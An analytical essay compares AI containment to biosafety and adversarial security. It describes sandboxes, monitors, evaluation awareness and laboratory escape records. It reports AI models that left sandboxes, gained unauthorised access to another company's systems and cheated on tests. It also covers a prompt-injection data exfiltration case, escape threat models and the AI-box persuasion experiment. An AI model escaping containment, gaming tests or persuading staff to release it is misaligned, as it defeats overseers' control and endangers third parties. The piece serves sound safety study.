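# Pathogens and Adversaries as Analogies for Containing AI

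## What it means to contain an AI, and for a hazard to model its confinement

AI containment is the use of barriers and procedures to keep an AI system, and the effects of its actions, inside a boundary its operators set. A breach is any unauthorised crossing of that boundary, whether accidental or deliberate. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the word for the barriers that would stop a future human-level AI from falsifying its tests, gathering resources or breaking into other computers. Companies now use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, for ordinary office work, and containment has become part of everyday engineering.

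Engineers who work on containing AI have a short record of their own to learn from, so they borrow from other fields. One is biosafety, the protection of people and the environment from accidental exposure to dangerous organisms. The microbes in a laboratory do not know that anyone is confining them. Other fields face an adversary, meaning an agent that observes a defence and chooses its actions in response, whether or not it is malicious. These fields include prisons, malware sandboxes (isolated computing environments in which analysts run suspicious programs), insider-threat programmes, which guard against people who misuse legitimate access, and biosecurity, which protects dangerous organisms from theft and deliberate release. Biosafety and the adversarial fields give conflicting advice on several points, and choosing between them means asking which of the two hazards an AI system resembles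 in the respects that matter for escape.

### What contains an AI system today

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes how the company contains its AI model, Claude. The company distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it can do.

Containment starts with limits on what an AI agent can reach and do. The agent's code runs in a sandbox or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system inside a real one, and the agent can reach only the files the user has placed there. Network controls block connections to all but approved addresses. Operators keep passwords outside this environment so that nothing inside can leak them. They also restrict the agent's tools, for instance by letting it read a database but not write to it.

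Agents are also supervised. Classifiers, which are often small AI models, inspect the agent's actions and the material it reads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists other safeguards, including filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal computations. It finds none of them reliable in every setting and therefore argues for using several together. Users supervise agents too, by approving or denying their requests. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. After the company added a sandbox that let the agent work freely inside a fixed boundary, the number of requests fell by 84%.

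A wall limits what the agent can do, while training and classifiers affect only what it tends to do or how often it is stopped. Anthropic says one automated checker catches roughly 83% of overeager actions, so it misses about one in six.

An operator cannot completely seal off an AI system, because its outputs are the reason for running it. A laboratory can publish everything it learns about a virus without releasing the virus, but an AI agent's product is the code it writes and the actions it takes, so the contained system itself produces what crosses the barrier. Tighter isolation therefore makes an agent less useful, and a coding agent without files, tools and a network would be of limited use. Claude runs code for Anthropic's chat product in a throwaway environment on the company's servers, where it can do little damage but also has no access to the user's own files.

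In one of Anthropic's own cases, an outside party showed that hidden instructions in a file could make an agent send a user's data to a stranger's account through Anthropic's own service. The product could not run unless the network filter allowed that service, so the service was on the approved list and the filter let the traffic pass. Every part of the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic's engineers concluded that approving a destination also approves every function an agent can reach there, and they narrowed the permission.

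Isolation has other drawbacks too. The virtual machine that confined one agent also prevented customers' security software from seeing inside it. Babcock and colleagues had worried that if a container is too awkward to use, a researcher will eventually break something important in it to get work done. They also pointed out that disconnecting a machine from the internet does not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware from the system under study. They saw containment as a way to test AI safely while developers work on better methods, and did not expect it to hold in the long run.

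### Situational awareness

A barrier that holds against something unaware of it may fail against something that knows about it. The relevant knowledge is usually called situational awareness, which for an AI system means knowing what it is, where it is running and whether anyone is testing or watching it.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gave a stricter definition with three conditions. The model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models of its type. It can recognise which of those stages it is in. Its knowledge is also self-locating, meaning that it recognises that these facts apply to itself. The paper illustrates this third condition with a story in which the actor Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that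 he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could have absorbed a great deal about safety tests and make no use of it because it has not recognised that it is the kind of thing people test.

Other definitions require more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes the ability to act on the knowledge. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) describes five levels: recognising oneself as an AI, telling one context from another, understanding one's own training, reasoning about how one's outputs will affect one's future, and predicting one's own behaviour. For containment, it is better to distinguish knowledge from action, since a system may have the knowledge and never use it against a barrier.

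Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge current models have. The best-established part of situational awareness seems to be evaluation awareness, which is knowing whether the present task is a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that models can now often detect a test, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on situational awareness as a whole as conflicted. A model that recognises a public benchmark may have memorised it, and one that describes its own habits may be repeating learned phrases. This doubt matters a good deal for claims about self-knowledge but less to someone who relies on a test, because a memorised cue that changes a model's behaviour spoils the result as much as real insight would.

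### A test for modelling one's confinement

A hazard models its confinement if it represents the barrier and uses that representation to choose its actions, so that its behaviour changes when the barrier changes. One possible test, which requires no access to the hazard's internal workings, is to change the barrier in a way the hazard can detect and see whether its behaviour shifts towards another way out.

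William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), used much the same test to distinguish minds from mechanisms. Iron filings drawn to a magnet through a card will press against the card forever rather than go around it. Air bubbles stay trapped under an upturned jar, although a slight descent would free them. But Romeo finds a way over a wall built between him and Juliet, and a frog under the jar explores until it comes out below the rim. Romeo and the frog can vary their path indefinitely to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to be in the way. James also reports experiments in which frogs without their cerebral hemispheres still often escaped from the jar, so passing the test does not require much of a brain, and certainly not situational awareness in Berglund's sense.

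*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses if its choices had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Because the floor is icy, the mouse has probability *p* = 0.75 of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If *q* is changed to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. The formal method gives each ordinary variable (the choice, the position, the reward) a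 partner called a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. For the choice, the mechanism is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter alters the other mechanisms one at a time. If the decision rule changes in response to changes in how choices lead to rewards, the mouse counts as an agent. In confinement, the barrier is one of the mechanisms that link an action to its outcome.

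The clause about awareness matters because an agent cannot adapt to a change it does not know about. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles its policy, to which it can adapt, from changes made afterwards without its knowledge. A prisoner who has not heard about a new alarm will set it off, but unlike a rock, he could have changed his plan if he had known.

The definition's answer also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent by itself, but it counts as one together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, a policy learned by trial and error and then frozen generally does not count, but the training process that produced it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points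 out that one can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the method finds an agent in only one of the drawings. It adds that the method is theoretical and not something to apply in practice. Both criticisms seem right, and they are a reason to use the test as a question about a particular hazard in a particular setting, with the system's boundary stated.

Something close to it is possible with AI systems, because researchers can replay a run. When Anthropic examined several of its 2026 containment incidents, its researchers re-ran the models from chosen points in the record, edited the evidence the models saw, and checked whether their actions changed.

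### Four cases

A spilled chemical does not model its confinement. Solvent that leaks from a drum into a tray with two cracks goes where gravity and pressure take it. If someone plugs one crack, more solvent comes out of the other, which can look like a switch to a new exit, but the solvent is still following the same rule. It will never run uphill for a metre to reach a drain on the far side, and an engineer with a drawing of the floor can predict where it will end up.

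An evolving microbe is harder to classify. A single bacterium that meets a disinfectant dies or survives without doing anything about it. But a population exposed to a weak disinfectant for many generations may come to consist of resistant descendants, and if the laboratory changes the disinfectant, selection will favour some other trait. The lineage together with natural selection therefore passes the test that the single bacterium fails, much as the thermostat passes together with its designers. This adaptation is slow and requires survivors, because selection cannot favour a way past a barrier that no variant has yet met. Similarly, an AI model that training has rewarded for getting round obstacles may have habits that carry it through a barrier, even if nothing in the model represents that barrier during the run.

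Suppose a thief carries the microbe out. The microbe is as inert as before, but the microbe and the thief together pass the test, because the thief will change plans if the freezer gets a new lock. Anthropic divides the risks from its agents into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and attack by outsiders, who may plant instructions in what the agent reads. In both misuse and attack, a human can plan what the agent does, whatever the model itself knows about its sandbox.

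A prisoner planning an escape clearly models his confinement. If the guards put a camera over the yard, he can plan to leave through the laundry instead. Unlike natural selection acting on a pathogen, he can also wait, behave well while the guards are watching, and learn from another prisoner's failed attempt.

An AI agent has no fixed place among the four, because its operators have some say in how much it can learn about its confinement. In an early version of one Anthropic product, the model ran inside its virtual machine with no awareness that it was in a sandbox. Babcock and colleagues hoped that containment could keep a system from learning which tripwires (automatic alarms and shutdowns) surrounded it. It is less clear how long operators can keep this control. Anthropic observes that its more capable models are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions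 that nobody thought to write down, which is also what the frog does under the jar.

### When an analogy supports a prediction

An argument from analogy starts from a familiar case with a known outcome and infers a similar outcome in a less familiar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews attempts to specify when such an inference is good. Counting similarities is not enough. For example, "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to flock together, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments gather in groups.

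The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an analogy is acceptable only if the shared features are causally related to the outcome in the familiar case and nobody has shown that the essential causal relations are missing from the new one. Physicists used fluid flow to guide the theory of heat until they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. On Hesse's account, that discovery made the analogy unacceptable. Her conditions are probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed rods would attract lightning. He based this on twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, without any known causal link. Which causal relations count as essential also depends on what one is trying to infer.

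Paul Bartha's later version keeps the core of the idea. It requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the predicted one, and reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. A closer likeness can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which resemble today's Mars more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life less likely, so the analogy gives better support for life on ancient Mars.

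Microbes and AI models can both multiply quickly, and both are hard to recall once they are out. These similarities help predict what follows an escape, but not where one will happen. Forecasts of where, when drawn from laboratory accidents, assume that the organism gets out wherever somebody's mistake has left a gap. If an AI system searches for gaps, that assumption no longer explains where it gets out, and the forecast no longer applies, however similar the two are in other ways.

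The prison analogy has to meet the same standard. A prisoner wants to be free and hides his preparations for escape. Anthropic has seen models leave a sandbox to finish an assigned task. Such a model searches for a way out, as a prisoner does, so lessons about escape routes may carry over. Lessons that depend on a wish for freedom, such as expecting long and patient concealment, need separate evidence.

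An analogy can therefore be sound on one point and useless on the next, and the comparison has to go question by question. Five questions matter most to someone who designs containment:

1. Where do breaches occur? They may be scattered wherever people slip up, or they may collect at the point that an opponent has found to be weakest.
2. How much does each added barrier help? A second wall multiplies the protection of the first only if whatever defeats one is no more likely to defeat the other.
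3. Are tests representative, so that good behaviour under examination predicts good behaviour elsewhere?
4. What part do staff play? They make mistakes, they can be deceived or recruited, and they are often the ones who notice that something is wrong.
5. What happens after a breach or a repair? A mended gap may be the end of the matter, or the next attempt may come somewhere else.

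## The case for the pathogen analogy

Biosafety specialists have decades of experience in confining organisms that can kill people, and most of the failures they have recorded began with human error, such as skipping a step or assuming that a colleague had checked a sample. Those who favour the pathogen analogy expect AI containment to fail in the same way. They worry less about what an AI system knows about its sandbox than about whether an engineer left the sandbox connected to the internet, and biosafety specialists already have routines for catching such mistakes.

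Biosafety also lets a laboratory contain a virus it barely understands, by taking more precautions than it probably needs and relaxing them later. This approach is appealing for AI while nobody can say for certain how much models know about their own situation.

### How biosafety works

The usual American reference is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health. It is advisory, but many agencies base their own requirements on it.

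A laboratory assesses the risk before work begins. Its staff ask how easily the organism infects people, how it spreads, how severe the disease is and where the strain came from. They also consider the planned procedures, because a centrifuge can turn a sample that is harmless in its tube into a mist people inhale. The organism and the procedures together determine the biosafety level (BSL). Someone outside the project then reviews the choice, and the laboratory checks that its staff have the skills for the work. It repeats the assessment when something changes. According to the manual, laboratories should err on the side of caution if data are scarce.

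| Level | Organisms | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease in healthy adults | Open bench, handwashing, no food or drink |
| BSL-2 | Moderate hazard, mainly through cuts, splashes or swallowing, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, gloves, a ventilated cabinet for work that creates droplets |
| BSL-3 | Serious or fatal disease that can spread through the air, such as tuberculosis | All open work in a cabinet, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward |
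| BSL-4 | High risk of fatal disease, usually with no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, an isolated zone, treatment of all exhaust air and waste |

Primary barriers stand between the organism and the worker. They include gloves, respirators and the biosafety cabinet, a hood that draws air away from the person using it and filters it. Secondary barriers are features of the building, such as doors, airflow and steam sterilisers for waste. They protect everyone else if a primary barrier fails.

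The rest of the system concerns people. Workers train on harmless material before they touch anything dangerous, and they report spills and needle injuries even when nobody falls ill. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must by law report any release. These reports let a laboratory learn from near misses, which are far more common than infections.

### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

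In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy centred on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic described as "modeled loosely after" the American biosafety levels. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and would have to apply stricter safeguards if a model crossed a threshold. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely open because, as Anthropic (2026) later explained, it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

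OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that now have such a framework. It says these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic has since moved away from the biosafety model. In October 2024 it stopped assigning levels to models and used the term only for groups of safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below, saying that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps ASLs only as a name for the protections on existing models. For future models, the company considers a fixed list of controls "overly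 rigid" and recommends instead that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, however they achieve this.

Part of the difficulty was the risk assessment. A laboratory can look up the anthrax bacterium in the manual, and the entry will probably still be right next year. Anthropic found its own thresholds much harder to apply. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't mean the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

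Anthropic also borrowed less from biosafety than the levels' name suggests. The ASL-3 protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These all defend against people, so they are closer to biosecurity. Under the current policy, Anthropic treats models that might act on their own much as a security department treats employees. It plans to search the records of its AI development for concerning behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

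The best-known principle borrowed from biosafety is that precautions should rise with the hazard and that a developer should decide on them in advance. That seems sensible for almost any dangerous technology, so it is weak evidence that AI systems escape the way microbes do. To judge whether they do, we have to look at how microbes escape.

### The record of infections and escapes

Stuart Blacksell and colleagues published the fullest recent count in *The Lancet Microbe* in 2024, as *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. This scoping review, a broad survey of existing reports, draws on journal articles and news stories. The team found 94 reports of infections, covering 309 people and 51 pathogens. Eight people died. The team also counted 16 accidental pathogen escapes from laboratories, including three each of anthrax, SARS and polio. Three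 quarters of the escapes involved organisms in risk group 3, the second most dangerous of four. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, which summarises the review, 69.3% of incidents were associated with procedural errors by staff.

About half of the 309 infections came from a single bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which many students handle in teaching laboratories. If the reports are at all representative, infections are most common where many people do routine work with an ordinary organism. Inexperience cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) described nine incidents that led to infections, and most of the people affected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. These nine cases suggest that training has limits, but they cannot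 show that experience is useless, since experienced people also do much of the work.

Neither study gives an accident rate, because neither has a figure for how much work was done without incident. American data come closer to providing one. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none fatal, and nobody outside the laboratories was infected. About 10,600 workers had approved access to the listed agents in 2010. If the number was similar in the other years, there was roughly one infection for every 6,800 worker-years.

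All such figures are probably substantial undercounts. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reviews earlier catalogues and finds none complete, partly because the underlying case studies depend on people reporting their own accidents. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* adds that in many cases investigators never find a spill, needle injury or other cause for a worker's illness.

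The 69.3% should therefore be read with caution, because it covers only published incidents and the people who wrote the original reports decided what to call an error. A more serious problem with applying it to AI is that human error explains only why a barrier had a gap. In a laboratory, that is nearly the whole explanation of a breach, since the organism contributes nothing except being there. Almost every AI breach could also be attributed to human error, because people write the software and configure the network, and a flaw in either is somebody's mistake. A high share of human error in both fields would not show that the two kinds of breach happen in the same way.

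### SARS in Beijing, 2004

After the SARS epidemic of 2003 ended, the virus infected people in laboratories in three places. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports one case from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, one from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan, and four from a single BSL-3 laboratory in China. Only the Chinese cases, in early 2004, led to infections among people who had never been near a laboratory.

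In March 2004 a 26-year-old graduate student spent two weeks at the national virology institute in Beijing. As far as anyone there knew, she was not handling live SARS virus. She fell ill on 25 March at home in Anhui province and took the train back to Beijing, where doctors at a hospital treated her for pneumonia. Her mother, a physician who had looked after her, caught the disease and died on 19 April. A nurse at the hospital also fell ill and infected five other people.

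The nurse's illness led health officials back to the student. The government announced the first cases on 22 April, four weeks after the student's first symptoms, and by then a second researcher from the institute was sick. Nine people fell ill in this outbreak. Officials closed the institute and quarantined several hundred contacts, and the chain of infection ended in May.

Investigators concluded that the likely source was a batch of virus that staff had treated to kill it and then moved from the high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one. Nobody had properly checked that the treatment worked. The investigators also found that two other researchers at the institute had caught SARS in February without anyone recognising it.

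The case suits the pathogen analogy well. The cabinets and air filters could not help, because staff carried the virus past them in a container they believed to be safe. The virus did nothing to cause this. An engineer who assumes, without checking, that a test environment is offline makes the same kind of mistake. In both cases, the remedy is for someone to verify the claim before anyone relies on it. The two unnoticed infections in February also have a counterpart. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three cases it found in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

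### Similar rules or similar escapes

Journalists and scientists often used the comparison in 2026, mostly to argue for regulation. Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, a report for CNN on the OpenAI incident, began with the strict regulations that govern experiments on dangerous viruses and said that no such rules exist to keep AI agents from escaping. This is roughly right, although laws in California, New York and the European Union do require AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Those laws fall far short of requiring specific containment measures comparable to the two sets of doors and inward airflow of a high-containment laboratory.

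In the satirical *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retells the year's AI incidents as a series of leaks from virus laboratories. Lab 1's virus infects a competitor, and another of its viruses reaches Europe. Nobody knows about the leak until Lab 1 has to disclose it before its infected competitors do. After each episode, an imaginary member of the public reacts, at first with mild concern and eventually by thinking that these people should not be regulating themselves. Rasmussen points out that virologists answer to their institutions and to local, federal and sometimes international authorities.

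Gold's argument is about oversight, and it is a good one. When a private laboratory takes a risk, strangers bear part of it, and the laboratory has reasons to keep quiet or to hurry. Gold quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, who says that AI companies have a strong incentive to go without security controls unless their competitors have them too. The argument doesn't depend on how the escape happens, so it would apply equally to a company that stored explosives or one that ran a private prison.

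The satire is much less helpful on how AI systems escape. Lab 1's viruses go on to commit academic fraud and found civilisations on stolen data, and part of the joke is that real viruses do nothing of the sort. A reader can accept everything Rasmussen says about oversight and still think that AI is a different kind of hazard from a pathogen.

Besides requiring barriers, virology's rules restrict which experiments can be done. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) compares the warnings about AI with the older dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities such as spreading more easily between mammals. New American rules make the most dangerous of these experiments harder to carry out. An AI regulator following this example would ask whether a company should run a particular test before asking how good its sandbox is. That may be the more useful lesson from virology,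 and it also holds however AI systems escape.

The narrower claim about escapes is that AI breaches begin with ordinary human lapses, and that the measures that reduce lapses in laboratories will reduce breaches at AI companies. This claim needs its own evidence. It meets Bartha's standard only if lapses could lead to breaches in an AI system in the same way they do in a laboratory.

### What the analogy predicts

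If the claim is right, breaches should occur wherever people handle AI systems, roughly in proportion to how much they handle them and how often they make mistakes. Routine, frequent jobs would then deserve the most attention, as *Salmonella* does in the laboratory. There would be little reason to expect breaches to cluster at the weakest point of an otherwise strong barrier unless people also worked there often.

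Each added barrier should help a great deal. A torn glove doesn't affect the building's air filters, so the chance that both fail at once is close to the product of their separate chances of failing. In Beijing, however, one false belief about a container let the virus past every barrier at once. Biosafety professionals know that such shared failures happen, but they expect them to come from bad procedures rather than from the organism.

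If AI is like a pathogen, tests of it should be trustworthy, because an inspector's presence doesn't affect whether a treated virus grows in a dish. Testing can still fail if the sample is too small or if nobody runs the test. More testing fixes both problems, provided that behaviour during the test matches behaviour later.

In the pathogen analogy, staff are both the main source of error and an alarm. A worker with an unexplained fever is often the first sign that a pathogen has escaped, so doctors need to know what their patients handle at work. Engineers don't fall ill when a model reaches the internet, so someone has to read monitoring records to detect the escape. An AI could also persuade staff to let it out, which a pathogen cannot do.

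A laboratory that investigates each accident honestly should become steadily safer, because its repairs accumulate. Once the Beijing institute checks every treated batch, for example, that route is closed, and the virus does not look for another. Such improvement is perhaps the most valuable thing biosafety has to offer AI companies, if it carries over.

### A search without foresight

The main objection is that a microbe does not look for gaps in its containment. The expected number of breaches each year is the number of gaps that an operator's mistakes leave in a barrier, multiplied by the probability that the hazard gets through each one. In laboratories that probability is small. Only 11 of the 639 American release reports, about 1.7%, involved an infection, and the reports cover only cases in which somebody had already noticed something wrong. Most mistakes do no harm because the organism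 is not near the gap while it is open. If the thing inside explores its surroundings, the probability rises, perhaps close to one for any gap it can find. Engineers with the same error rate would then see many more breaches, and the laboratory record would be a poor guide to how many.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that microbes do find gaps, through evolution. Sacha Pidot and colleagues, in *Increasing tolerance of hospital* Enterococcus faecium *to handwash alcohols* (2018), tested 139 samples of a gut bacterium that two Melbourne hospitals had collected between 1997 and 2015, a period when hospitals came to rely heavily on alcohol hand rubs. Samples from after 2010 were on average about ten times better at surviving alcohol than the older ones. When the team wiped contaminated cage floors with alcohol and then put mice on them, the tolerant bacteria were better at colonising the animals.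 These bacteria carried mutations in genes for taking up and using sugars, which few people designing a disinfectant would have thought to examine.

The study is limited evidence of a search. It shows a change over time in two hospitals, and the bacteria may have become tolerant for some reason other than the hand rub. In the main survival test, the researchers also used alcohol well below the strength of a hand rub to bring out differences between samples. But the mouse experiment used full-strength alcohol, and the hand rub is a plausible explanation for the tolerance.

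Engineered microbes give a clearer example, because their designers know exactly what the barrier is. A kill switch is a set of genes that destroys the cell outside its permitted surroundings. In a common design, the cell makes a poison unless a chemical supplied only in the laboratory keeps the poison gene switched off. A single mutation that breaks this gene can let the cell survive without the chemical. Researchers measure the escape frequency, the fraction of cells that survive when they should die, and the National Institutes of Health have recommended a limit of one in 100 million.

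Even at the recommended limit, a large population can have many survivors. If a fraction *f* escapes from a population of *N* cells, the expected number of survivors is *f* × *N*. A litre of dense bacterial culture holds about 10¹² cells, so the limit allows an expected 10⁻⁸ × 10¹² = 10,000 survivors. Two independent switches that each fail once in a million cells would reduce the expected number to one, with about a 63% chance of at least one survivor. A population may also lose its kill switch before anyone needs it. If the poison leaks a little and slows growth, cells that have lost the switch outgrow the rest while still inside the laboratory.

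Designers can do much better once they know how mutants escape. Alexis Rovner and colleagues, in *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids* (2015), altered the bacterium *E. coli* so that several of its essential proteins needed an ingredient that does not occur in nature. They also removed genes through which a mutation could have restored normal growth. They found no escapees among roughly 10¹¹ cells of their best strain. This result is impressive, but it is still compatible with a true escape rate of 3 in 10¹¹, which would mean about 30 survivors in the litre of culture.

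These cases show that a hazard can find a gap without knowing that it is confined. Selection can act on an enormous number of variants at once and keeps whatever works, so it can produce routes past a barrier that the designers never considered. AI training is somewhat similar. Developers reward models for completing tasks and presumably don't set out to teach them to cheat, but Gold reports that every frontier model the UK's AI Security Institute recently tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time.

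But selection requires survivors, which is why laboratories prefer a barrier that kills everything to one that kills nearly everything. Selection is also less likely to produce an escape that takes several changes, none of them useful alone. If two mutations each occur in one cell in a million and neither helps without the other, the population mostly has to wait for a cell that happens to have both. This is largely why the containment of Rovner's strain is hard to escape. Selection also takes generations, which in the Melbourne hospitals meant years, so people who keep testing their disinfectants have time to notice the change.

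Unlike evolution, an AI agent that can plan can take a step that gains it nothing by itself because it expects to need it for the next one. In the OpenAI incident, as Gold describes it, the models used an unknown flaw in one piece of software to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter another company's systems. This all happened within a test, not over generations. A barrier that is safe from evolution because defeating it takes three unlikely changes may therefore be much less safe from a system that can work out all three beforehand.

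## The case for the adversary analogy

Supporters of the adversary analogy base their case on an AI system's ability to plan, which evolution lacks. They want engineers to assume that the system will eventually try any weakness they have overlooked. The distinction they rely on, between a hazard without intent and an opponent trying to win, is much older than today's AI systems.

### Wiener's two devils

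The classic statement is in Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He described science as a game against disorganisation and asked which of two devils the scientist is playing against.

The Augustinian devil is only an absence of order. A scientist may need all his resources to work out what it is doing, but it will not then change its behaviour to confuse him further. The Manichaean devil, named after a religion in which good and evil are rival powers, is an opponent that hides its policy and changes it when anyone begins to work it out. It also bluffs, and a good bluffer gains even from the hands he plays honestly, because nobody can be sure he is not bluffing.

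The two devils call for different habits. A physicist can take his time over an experiment because nature does not adapt to his methods, so his success depends on his best moments. A chess player has to guard against his worst moments, since an alert opponent will exploit a single mistake. Wiener admitted that he had done effective scientific work while carelessness kept spoiling his chess. If containing an AI system is more like chess than laboratory work, a team has to worry about the times when it is least careful.

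Wiener noticed that germs fit neither description neatly. Just when doctors seem to have conquered a disease, the germ may mutate and show traits that look like a deliberate response. He compared learning machines to the djinnee in the fisherman's bottle, though he did not assign them to either devil. Such a machine bases its decisions on what it has learned, and nothing obliges it to decide as people would.

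### Satan's computer

The cases come from computer security. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) examines cryptographic protocols, in which computers exchange about two to five messages to identify each other or agree on a secret key. These programs are hard to get right, despite being short, because an opponent may control the network and alter the messages. The designer is in effect programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper calls this Satan's computer, as opposed to Murphy's computer, the ordinary kind, which goes wrong only by chance.

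Needham had himself helped to design a protocol in 1978, and one of its flaws went unnoticed for seventeen years. An attacker could sit between two honest parties and convince one of them that he was the other, without breaking any encryption. The attack resembles a trick for playing chess by post against two grandmasters, in which the trickster passes each one's moves to the other. Random faults would practically never produce this sequence of messages, so engineers could have tested the protocol against such faults for all seventeen years without finding the flaw.

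The same paper reports that most real security failures in banking and electricity metering came from blunders in design and management. These failures fit the adversary analogy better than the pathogen analogy, because the blunders did their damage when people went looking for them. One prepayment meter system protected the value on a customer's token but not the tariff, so a token with a tiny tariff could keep a meter running almost for ever. Chance corruption of the tariff would have overcharged customers as well as undercharging them, whereas somebody who wanted free electricity would make the same error repeatedly in his own favour.

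Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, told readers to imagine an intelligent and malicious adversary inside their system, constantly trying new ways to subvert it. Most engineers have to imagine something intelligent inside their system, but those containing an AI actually have it there. People disagree about whether it will behave like Schneier's adversary.

### Boxed AIs and imprisoned gangsters

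Babcock and colleagues assumed that an AI might try to escape. Their threat model, a description of who might attack a system and how, starts from the theory that an advanced AI with almost any goal will develop subgoals that include preserving itself and acquiring resources. They then matched the AI's possible abilities to escape routes. An AI that is good at planning and hacking might exploit a software flaw, while one that is good at manipulation might get staff to release it. They also looked up the major sandboxing and virtual-machine products and found that every one had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years.

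The best-known demonstration of how an AI might escape by persuading staff is Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, kept meeting people who thought an AI sealed in a computer would be harmless if it could only exchange text with its programmers. He replied that a mind well beyond the human level would persuade the programmers to release it, and in 2002 he offered to play the AI himself. The other player, the gatekeeper, could resolve in advance never to give in. They talked in a private chat for at least two hours. If Yudkowsky failed to get out, he would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first run and $20 in the second.

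Yudkowsky could not offer real bribes or threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that released the AI did not count. The gatekeeper could resist by any means, including stubbornness, as long as he kept talking. Neither player would ever reveal what they had said. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports that he won both runs. He then played three more for stakes of thousands of dollars, won the first, lost the other two and stopped.

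These results establish very little. Because the transcripts are secret, nobody else can tell which argument worked, whether it depended on the gatekeeper's prior beliefs, or whether it would work on a trained operator with more to lose than $20. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that readers could not say they would have acted differently, but it also prevents them from finding out whether they would have. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases would be compatible with a true release rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* lists 26 more runs by Justin Corwin, who approached his own subjects, set no time limit, and also got out in some runs but not all.

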